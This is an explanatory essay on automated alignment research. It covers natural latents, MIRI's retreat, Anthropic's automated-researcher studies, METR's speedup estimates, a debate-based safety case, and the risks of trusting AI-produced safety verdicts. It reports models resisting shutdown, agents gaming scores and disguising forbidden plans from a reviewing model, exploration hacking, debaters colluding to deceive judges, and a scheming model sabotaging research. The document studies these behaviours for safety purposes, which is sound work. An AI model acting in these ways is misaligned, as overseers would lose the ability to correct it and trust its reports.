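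The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is an example. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in two well-separated regions. Measuring either region gives almost exactly the same temperature, which satisfies redundancy. Someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about one region from the details of the other, which satisfies mediation.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if A is natural, Alice can calculate it from any latent B Bob might use, provided that B also satisfies mediation. Mediation requires B to contain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes A because A can be read from either part. Bob might describe the gas in terms that no physicist has ever used, but his description would still determine its temperature.

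They also prove that no weaker conditions give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the whole of X₁ as his latent, since knowing X₁ leaves nothing more for X₁ to reveal about X₂. Alice must then be able to work out A from X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so she must be able to work out A from X₂ alone too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The results also hold approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times and notes which side came up more often in the first 1,000 flips. She could usually work this out from the other 1,000, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the coin's exact bias can work out what Carol noted with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

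If "the diamond is in the vault" were a natural latent, a predictor that met the theorem's conditions would have to contain that information, however strange its internal variables were, so a direct translator would have something to find. Wentworth and Lorell also argue that systems with limited capacity should tend to represent natural latents, because these are the smallest summaries that explain how the parts of the world are connected. They cite babies' ability to learn words from a handful of examples as evidence that people already share most of the relevant concepts.

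But many pairs of variables have no natural latent. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and divide the world into those parts the same way, whereas people want help from a superhuman predictor because its predictions are better than theirs. Even where a translation must exist, the theorem provides no method for finding it and no estimate of the computation required. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

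An approximate translation can also fail in exactly the cases that matter for safety. Suppose thieves tamper with the cameras in one case out of 10,000, and a translation of "the diamond is in the vault" is wrong in exactly those cases. The remaining uncertainty about the diamond would be at most about 0.0015 bits, so the translation would look almost perfect by this measure even though it failed in every case of tampering.

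### Early doubts and MIRI's retreat

In 2016 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics examined them, and a staff member spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda. The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

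The review left more doubt about the agenda's value than these judgements might suggest. One of the five results was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, but no outside academic reviewed it because MIRI had not yet written it up. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the roughly $1.5 million a year it had considered. The next year it renewed its support and increased it to $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017).

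MIRI (2024) announced that it would prioritize policy and communications over research. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, while policymakers and the public had responded to its warnings better than it expected. That June its Agent Foundations team left to work independently. MIRI said that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown more pessimistic about getting significant results in time. It still praised the team for "a true attempt to tackle one of the most crucial challenges humanity faces".

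MIRI's decision is therefore evidence that the work is slow, but not that its questions are wrong. In a discussion of a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), an employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that became basic to later discussions of agency.

### Whether the theory fits modern networks

Critics also doubt that theorems about ideal agents apply to trained networks. Turner and colleagues proved that optimal policies tend to seek power, and inferred that agents would tend to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues in reply that a result about most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how a particular agent will behave, because training doesn't choose an agent's values at random.

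Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2026 that unfinished tasks can lead some frontier models to resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any sequence of an agent's actions into a test for shutdown resistance. This behavior resembles what the theory predicts, but it may have a different cause. Gemini stopped disabling its shutdown script once Google DeepMind clarified the model's instructions, which would be surprising if self-preservation alone explained the behavior.

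Alex Altair, an independent researcher, defends the field in *Agent foundations*. He wants to understand a real phenomenon, agents, using almost entirely mathematical methods, but nobody is yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones. He says this differs both from the work of scientists, who usually look for a theory that explains what they observe, and from that of mathematicians, who can prove theorems about objects that correspond to nothing in the world.

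He doesn't run experiments because powerful agents don't exist yet, would be dangerous to build, and differ from current models in the respects he wants to understand. He argues that researchers already know the laws that govern computers and learning algorithms, so they need a better understanding of the information they have rather than more data. He compares this to Alan Turing's work on computability, which didn't depend on experiments with computers.

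A commenter on Altair's essay objects that experiments show whether a mathematical model describes anything real. Researchers can already study humans and somewhat agentic AI models, and the commenter asks why a theory that describes neither would apply to the first powerful AI systems. Computation may also be unusual, since many other intuitive ideas have never had such a neat formal definition.

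Another commenter replies that first-principles thinking produced information theory, Turing machines and many of Einstein's ideas, and that most experiments also lead nowhere. The critic answers that the physics theories gained acceptance because scientists later tested them. Some defenders of the field say it also concerns today's people, markets and language models, and that researchers study ideal agents mainly because the mathematics for realistic ones doesn't exist yet. If so, a theory of ideal agents could be a useful first step, but it can't yet support a conclusion about Agent N+1.

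### What AI-produced proofs can contribute

MIRI retreated mainly for lack of time, so AI that speeds up the mathematics could weaken its reason for retreating. One commenter on the announcement about the Agent Foundations team wanted the field to be ready for a possible period of AI-assisted research. In 2026 AI systems proved famous conjectures that had been open for decades. A theorist with a precise conjecture about tiling agents now has good reason to give it to a model.

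Many questions in agent foundations have not yet been made precise. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair lists formally defining a concept and proving theorems about it as separate tasks. He writes that people should generally agree that a definition captures the concept's important features, and that the definition should give clear answers about standard examples. For instance, he asks what would make a bottle cap, a rolling ball or biological evolution count as an optimiser. He uses proofs to understand how systems behave and doesn't expect them to produce a provably safe AI.

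Soares and colleagues' work on the shutdown button shows how proving a theorem differs from choosing the right definition. They proved that their agent won't give up anything to change the chance that the button is pressed, which sounds like what a designer wants. The failure with the construction machines follows from the same theorem. A proof checker could confirm both results, but it couldn't determine that the second makes the definition unacceptable.

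Researchers who tried earlier models reported much the same division. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a collaborator of Lorell's says models were good at finding known facts and writing code, and could occasionally finish a technically dense but conceptually simple proof, but were "almost always useless" for anything novel. This exchange predates the proofs of autumn 2026, so it is a poor guide to what the newest models can prove. In *What kind of alignment research do you hope to speed up anyway?*, one contributor thought models were nowhere near useful for inventing something like logical induction. Another replied that proving new theorems involves both inventing concepts and finding proofs, and compared AI's help to robots doing the heavy lifting in a job.

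Faster proofs could still help people choose definitions. A researcher could propose a definition of corrigibility, ask a model to derive its consequences, and reject the definition if it led to a machine without an off switch. This would shorten a cycle that used to take months or years, but someone would still have to think of the situations worth checking and recognise the bad consequences.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* is optimistic about work that formal methods can check. That optimism applies to verifying a proof, but not to deciding whether the theorem is about the right thing. If Agent N produced a machine-checked proof that Agent N+1 is corrigible, a reviewer could trust every step and still not know whether the proof's definition of corrigibility covers what the company cares about, or whether a trained network satisfies the proof's assumptions. Agent N might even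 have chosen the definition because reviewers tend to find it convincing.

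## What automated alignment researchers have achieved

A proof checker shows within minutes whether a model's proof is valid. Alignment experiments can give similar feedback if people choose a numerical score in advance and let AI agents try to raise it. Two studies from Anthropic's research fellowship used this approach in 2026. The agents, called automated alignment researchers (AARs), proposed methods, ran the experiments and analysed the results themselves.

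### Raising a weak-to-strong score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's ceiling that training closes. Two people had reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97.

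The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Two people have at most 336 hours between them in a week, so the result is better evidence of what cheap, plentiful effort can do than of the agents' skill per hour. Anthropic suggests that the agents may make up for their weaker sense of which ideas are promising by testing many of them.

Each copy could run code, read the others' findings on a shared forum and submit methods to a server that returned their PGR. Each also received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times the human baseline. Prescribing a detailed workflow made their results much worse. When free to choose, they ran small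 tests before committing to larger ones.

These results all came from chat data. When Anthropic applied the best method to other tasks, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still about twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. That test covered a single method with a simple way of scoring, so it is weak evidence that the approach fails at scale. But Anthropic also found that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

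Some agents raised the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one ignored the teacher and had the student pick whichever answer came up most often. In coding, where the task was to predict whether programs worked, one agent ran them to find out. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. They would have been useless for the intended purpose, because the weak teacher stands in for people overseeing work they can't check, who would have no tests to run.

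### Ten failures with public benchmarks

A second study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure. On each benchmark, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves is

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

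A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, its combined score is 30% rather than 50%, so an agent gains little from improving only one. The table gives the score of the best method for each failure.

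| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
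| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |

These percentages don't rank the failures by difficulty, because the benchmarks differ and so do the models the agents were trying to fix.

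For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Another model checked the code against the paper and the rules, which banned copying answers from a stronger model and training on benchmark data. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and a separate program scored the model.

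The agents never saw the test questions, and each failure had one further benchmark that they didn't know existed. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark in all ten cases. Some hidden tests were more demanding than others. The power-seeking test used unseen games from a benchmark the agents had already optimised against, while the prompt injection test used a new setting in which the model has tools.

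Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and applied it to models up to 4.7 times larger, where the gains held. They also ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one model writes scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and grades the responses. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure and conversation length. This is the cleanest test, because the researchers hadn't used Petri to choose the method.

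The methods that produced these improvements also made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The headline results do not show this decline, which is reported in an appendix to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The methods passed the check on general ability because it had only a few hundred questions and could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The abstract of the paper's first version said that the methods preserved general capability, but the revised version says that they largely preserve it.

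A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score through random variation. Other agents formatted their training data like a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model wouldn't recognize it. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

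### Thirty ideas from human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had already published on at least one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

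Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea once for the research team to implement, and they never saw a score or had a chance to revise it. The agents could learn from every failed attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and improved the safety score. A researcher who had seen that result would presumably have changed something and tried again.

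The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved each score by 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points above the true value. Many of the gaps between agents and people may well be too large for luck to explain, but the size of the agents' lead isn't a reliable measure of how much better their ideas were.

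Chen and colleagues also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and these did about as well as 30 runs without one. Human ideas may still be useful, because every agent began by reading a survey of human research. Most of the agents' proposals were already familiar. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published approach, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. When the researchers accepted only methods that a model judged novel, the result did much better in the Petri audit for power seeking and worse for sycophancy.

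In its authors' view, the study supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods at about $4 an hour, and people refine what the agents find.

### Training a stronger successor

One experiment in the August study comes close to the case of Agent N and Agent N+1. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. It worked on all ten failures together, and Petri supplied the score. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one failure significantly worse or made the model more likely to recognise tests or refuse harmless requests.

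After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent used only about 2,400 training examples, while published training procedures for open models use hundreds of thousands.

The result is impressive for so little data, but the 65% is the best of many attempts on the audit the agent was optimising. The audit covers only behaviour the researchers already knew to look for, and they didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. So the experiment shows that a model can help correct known faults in a stronger one, but it didn't test whether the weaker model could confirm that no other faults remain.

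### How much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

AI also speeds up the research that makes models more capable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 estimating the speedup. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

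Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

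Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

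Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the rate of progress would require much more than doubling researchers' productivity. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, improving algorithms s times as fast takes s² times as much labour, or four to nine times as much in this case. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly guesses that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive. She calls this very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve.

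None of these figures measures progress in alignment. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR reached a conclusion. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will fall behind because its harder experiments take longer. If a failure appears only after a model has been working for two days, five agents can complete only five tests, rather than about 150, in 48 hours.

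### What the successful tasks have in common

In both Anthropic studies, human researchers did much of the difficult thinking before the agents started. In the April study, they chose PGR as the metric, the two models and the data. In the August study, they read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from every candidate benchmark, and kept only the benchmarks on which the model had clear room to improve. The agents received a score soon after each attempt, and the researchers withheld some test data so that an agent couldn't succeed just by memorising answers.

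Skye and Eam (2026) copied this arrangement in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*. They gave GPT 6.1 Sol 12 hours to restore safe behaviour to a version of Google's Gemma 4 that had been altered to stop it refusing harmful requests. The agent could test its work on 338 questions any number of times. They withheld another 337 until it had committed to a final version.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) classifies benchmark design as conceptual research, separate from the experiments that use the benchmarks, and says it is often the hardest part of empirical work. Experiments that look routine also require judgement. For example, Bowkis and colleagues note that agents searching for misbehaviour have to decide what to look for, how to build a test, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present the results.

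Current models seem much weaker at open-ended work than at raising a given score, and they still need someone to choose a score worth raising. The latest update on model capabilities, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one task was to design a new evaluation of AI systems, and that METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, even though the length of the tasks they can complete is still growing exponentially.

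### Why oversight and latent knowledge lack such a score

Chen and colleagues contrast their ten failures with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, which they call hard to supervise. Researchers can't score an oversight method on the tasks it is meant for, because nobody knows which verdicts on those tasks are right. They also can't score a reporter on questions that no person can answer. On the questions they can label, a human simulator does as well as a direct translator, so an agent might test thousands of reporters against those labels and reach a score of 100% without making an honest reporter any more likely.

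The agents in the April study had a score, the PGR, for their work on weak-to-strong training, which is a form of scalable oversight. The researchers could calculate it only because they had the correct answers and hid them from the teacher. Anthropic hopes that agents will eventually find methods general enough to train other agents to judge fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. Before relying on such a method, someone would have to decide whether the mistakes of a half-billion-parameter model are similar enough to those of a human expert, and a PGR of 0.97 provides no evidence about that.

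## What must be shown before automated alignment research is relied on

In Anthropic's studies, a program scored every method, so the researchers could tell which ones had worked. Nobody can score Agent N's conclusion that Agent N+1 is very unlikely to be scheming. That conclusion could be false because Agent N is sabotaging the research or because it made an honest mistake. A company needs separate evidence for each possibility, because a loyal Agent N may overlook the same flaw as its reviewers, while a scheming one could do excellent work on every question except the one that matters to it.

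### A safety case based on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to argue to rule out sabotage, such as faked data or false claims in a paper, by an AI system that does research inside an AI company. They call the argument a sketch because much of the evidence it needs doesn't exist yet.

The company runs two copies of the system. One answers developers' questions but can't run code. The other works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The sketch leaves out questions that involve value judgements and assumes that the system is not extremely superhuman.

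The developers train the system through prover–estimator debate, in which one model splits its case into subclaims and the other estimates how likely they are. "Honest" in this sketch means giving correct answers. The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
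3. While the system is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

If all four claims are true, the system can't do serious harm in this setting even if it is trying to, because the fourth claim covers the case where every remaining error is the most harmful one possible.

### What would support the four claims

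For the first claim, the developer would need a proof that good debaters can exist without an impossible amount of computing power, and signs that further training no longer improves the debaters much. But a debater can also stop improving because it avoids strategies that would earn a high reward, which researchers call exploration hacking. For instance, it might never use an effective counterargument because it doesn't want people to learn of it. The reward then levels off just as it would if training had succeeded.

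Buhl and colleagues therefore want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. They don't know how to get one and call this a major gap. One idea is to freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training her opponent, Bob, against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that training had not been stuck. They say their reason for focusing on exploration hacking rather than other training failures is "mostly a hunch". Still, they prefer this problem to detecting schemers because the reward in a debate is well defined and scheming isn't.

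The second claim compares debate with an imaginary process, M, in which the debaters raise every possible argument and counterargument and judges rule on every branch. M is too large to run. The claim is true if debate gives nearly the same answers as M and M's answers are mostly true. Proofs about prover–estimator debate, published after the sketch, support the first condition for arguments that still hold despite small errors.

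The second half depends on people, whose systematic mistakes would not average out over training. A developer could test judges on mathematics problems with known answers, but good results there might not carry over to questions without known answers. Since people can't judge every training debate, a model has to imitate them, and the developer must show that it does so accurately. M could also go wrong if a debater changed the meaning of a word between subclaims. For example, Agent N might use "tested" in one part of its report to mean that Agent N+1 had passed an automatic check, and in another to mean that a person had read Agent N+1's transcripts. A judge who saw only one of these subclaims wouldn't notice the change. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover–estimator debate doesn't include it.

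The third claim is needed because a model may stop being honest once it is in use. It may meet unfamiliar questions, or it may have behaved well only to get through training. The proposed remedy is to keep training. Debates assess every answer and action, and the developers update the model after every k steps. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do and T the number of decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the total loss compared with a fully aligned system is then at most

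ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first term comes from problems that continue until the next update, and the second from errors that debate doesn't catch. With k = 10 and ε′ = 0.1%, the first term averages 0.1ρ per decision after 10,000 decisions and 0.001ρ after 100 million. The second stays at 0.001ρ per decision however long training continues. So the formula is reassuring only if ρ is small. If one decision could release a dangerous model, correcting the system afterwards would be too late.

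For the fourth claim, the developer works out how many bad actions successful sabotage would require and shows that the system is unlikely to take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad on average, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, only about one run in ten million will contain ten or more. The average alone doesn't guarantee this, because a system that took ten bad actions in one run and none in the next nine would have the same average, and its sabotage would succeed in one run out of ten.

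The sketch therefore adds a final check, in which a separately trained version of the model debates each finished paper several times. The developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a paper could pass and still be misleading without being false. A paper that leaves out a failed test might do this.

They conclude that the whole argument is not strong with the techniques available in 2025. They expect the fourth claim to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. It might hold for most of the papers Agent N writes, but probably not for its verdict on Agent N+1, because one wrong verdict could be enough to get a misaligned model deployed.

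### Whether honest debate settles a model's motives

UK AISI also published the sketch as an online post, and several readers doubted that rewarding honest debate would make a model safe. One pointed out that a capable debater might care about something other than winning. If both debaters would rather escape their developers' control than win, they could gain by cooperating to deceive the judge, whatever the game rewards.

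One of the sketch's authors replied that the exploration guarantee is meant to cover this case. If Bob deliberately ignores a flaw in Alice's argument, he gives up the reward for pointing it out. Evidence that neither debater could gain much by trying other strategies would therefore be evidence against collusion. The author conceded that the team had only early ideas for obtaining such evidence, and that the sketch says little about collusion between the debaters and the model that judges them.

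This reply makes the model's motives less important while training continues and single actions can't do much harm, but it doesn't establish that the model wants to be honest. The model's motives become important again when it can do something irreversible before the next update. Buhl and colleagues list the step from honest answers to aligned actions as an open problem.

Another reader argued that the reply leaves nearly all the difficulty in the exploration guarantee. A debater might know a password that the judge could check at once, but trying arguments at random would almost never produce it, so training might never reveal that the model was withholding it. A complete guarantee would have to make the model give people any knowledge they could verify. That is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and the reader thought it might be almost as hard as alignment itself. The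 reader thought it quite feasible, though, to prevent particular kinds of exploration hacking in models of limited ability, which may be all that a company needs from Agent N.

Another worry was that debates could lead human judges to questions they have never considered, and that philosophical mistakes are often hard to talk people out of. One author replied that a debater could argue that a question lies beyond the range where human judgement is reliable, just as people who knew only Newton's theory could still know the range of speeds and distances at which it had been tested. The system would then decline to answer, which would leave some of the AI's knowledge unused but would not mislead anyone. This helps only if the company can manage without the answer, and "Is Agent N+1 scheming?" may be one of the questions the system has to decline.

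### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside and argue that an agent's honest errors could be harder to detect than those of human researchers.

The first reason is that training can select for errors that reviewers miss. Suppose some research contains ten obvious errors, of which reviewers catch nine, and ten subtle ones, of which they catch one. Ten errors remain. If the developers penalise the agent for every error that reviewers catch, it may learn to avoid the obvious errors but keep making the subtle ones. Reviewers then find one error instead of ten, so the research seems far more reliable, even though nine undetected errors remain, only one fewer than before. The effect is worse on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, because reviewers approve some wrong answers and training then rewards those answers.

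AI agents also make mistakes that people rarely make. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would let the model being tested see the test's purpose. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might never think to look at the file name. Models can also sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small details of style, so a model could identify a test's origin from features that no human reviewer would check.

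Reviewers who have to read a lot of AI-written research quickly will miss more errors. Some of its arguments may rely on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns that a model has learned from more data than anyone could read. Once agents choose the measures of success as well as trying to score well on them, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that uses it.

Human scientists also make many errors, but they can usually correct them. Belief in the aether did little damage before the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 ended it. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, have corrected their errors less well. In alignment, the test that exposes an error may be deploying a misaligned model. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback.

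### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can also be wrong when every study in it is sound. Suppose Agent N runs ten studies of Agent N+1. Each has a 90% chance of looking safe if Agent N+1 is safe, and a 30% chance if it is scheming. The company starts out thinking that the two possibilities are equally likely, and all ten studies look safe. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming is now

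0.3¹⁰ / (0.3¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰) = 1/59,050, or about 0.002%.

Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption, such as a particular theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case every study looks safe 90% of the time whether or not the model is scheming. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten studies is then

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035,

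compared with 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, for a safe model. The probability of scheming is therefore about 9%, roughly 5,000 times higher than the first calculation suggested.

| Studies that look safe | Probability of scheming if the studies are independent | Probability of scheming with the doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |

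The last six studies barely lower the probability of scheming, and a thousand more would not bring it below 9%. They can't show that the assumption is false, because a false assumption also makes their results look safe. Ten safe results should even raise the company's estimate that the assumption is false from 10% to about 18%. One good test of the assumption would help more than any number of further studies that rely on it. If an earlier experiment had reduced the probability that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the same ten studies would have left a 1% probability of scheming.

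This calculation is easy because the shared assumption and its probability of being false are given. Bowkis and colleagues expect many dependencies to go unnoticed. Copies of Agent N share weights and training data, reviewers share biases, and studies share methods. Comparing the studies two at a time may not reveal these dependencies. For example, if you toss two coins and record the result of each and whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 gains an ability that several studies assumed it lacked, those studies all fail together.

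Engineers who write safety cases sometimes use Bayesian networks to map connections in their evidence, which helps with the connections they know about. Another proposal is to have one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then score those studies by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have much less to read, but a good summary of research with a shared mistake would probably contain the mistake too. Repeated debates about one paper have a similar limit. If a false paper has a 20% chance of passing each debate, it would pass five independent debates only 0.03% of the time. If it passes because the judges share a misconception, the other four debates add very little protection.

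### Training for work that nobody can check

More human feedback would reward the same mistakes, so Bowkis and colleagues look at two alternatives. Both have a missing part.

One approach is to train an agent on tasks that people can check and rely on its skill carrying over to tasks they can't. A developer might train Agent N to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it would learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The two tasks are similar, and an agent might need to understand what drives a model's behaviour to do well at the first. But if the existing tests are poor measures of honesty, the agent has only learned to predict the results of poor tests. To find out whether its skill carried over, someone would have to judge its experiments, and the developer chose this method because nobody could do that reliably.

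Bowkis and colleagues aren't convinced by the argument, which some people make, that models' good writing shows training on a wide range of checkable tasks will improve fuzzy work too. They note that people can judge writing and so could train models on it directly. There is no theory that predicts when a skill will carry over, and no independent way to check that it has.

Scalable oversight could provide that check by breaking the work into pieces that people can judge. But some pieces will still be hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about Agent N+1. Decomposition still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

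Judgments about subclaims also have to be combined into an overall conclusion. In many debates, the conclusion follows if the subclaims are true, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues think no existing protocol handles this well. Prover–estimator debate requires probabilities for subclaims in combination, but that doesn't help if neither debater has noticed what the studies have in common.

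Researchers can test both approaches on questions that seem unanswerable to the people or agents involved but aren't, as in the sandwiching experiments with non-experts. They could also have agents continue real research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, so that the researchers know the outcome but the agents don't. Asking agents to forecast sets of related events would directly test whether they can combine evidence that isn't independent.

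### From experiments to harder questions

Carlsmith is more hopeful, largely because he thinks people are good at judging experimental science. He distinguishes assessing a piece of work from assessing the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because competent professors wrote it. People know much less about how Agent N works, so they have to rely more on checking its output, at least until they understand Agent N better.

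How well people can check research depends on its type. Some research is judged by whether a number goes up. Most experimental science is less clear-cut, but results, predictions and further experiments gradually settle many disagreements. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts about the distant future, people can do little except think and argue, and often they never agree. Carlsmith considers much of alignment research experimental. If AI can do that part safely, it can run huge numbers of experiments on oversight, generalisation, interpretability and the detection of scheming. The results would give people better ways to judge conceptual work, which they could then automate too.

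He also expects help from outside the field, because companies that want AI to do biology or physics will run into many of the same evaluation problems and will have strong commercial reasons to solve them. But he acknowledges that the solutions could come too late if AI research accelerates quickly, and that mistakes in alignment may do more harm.

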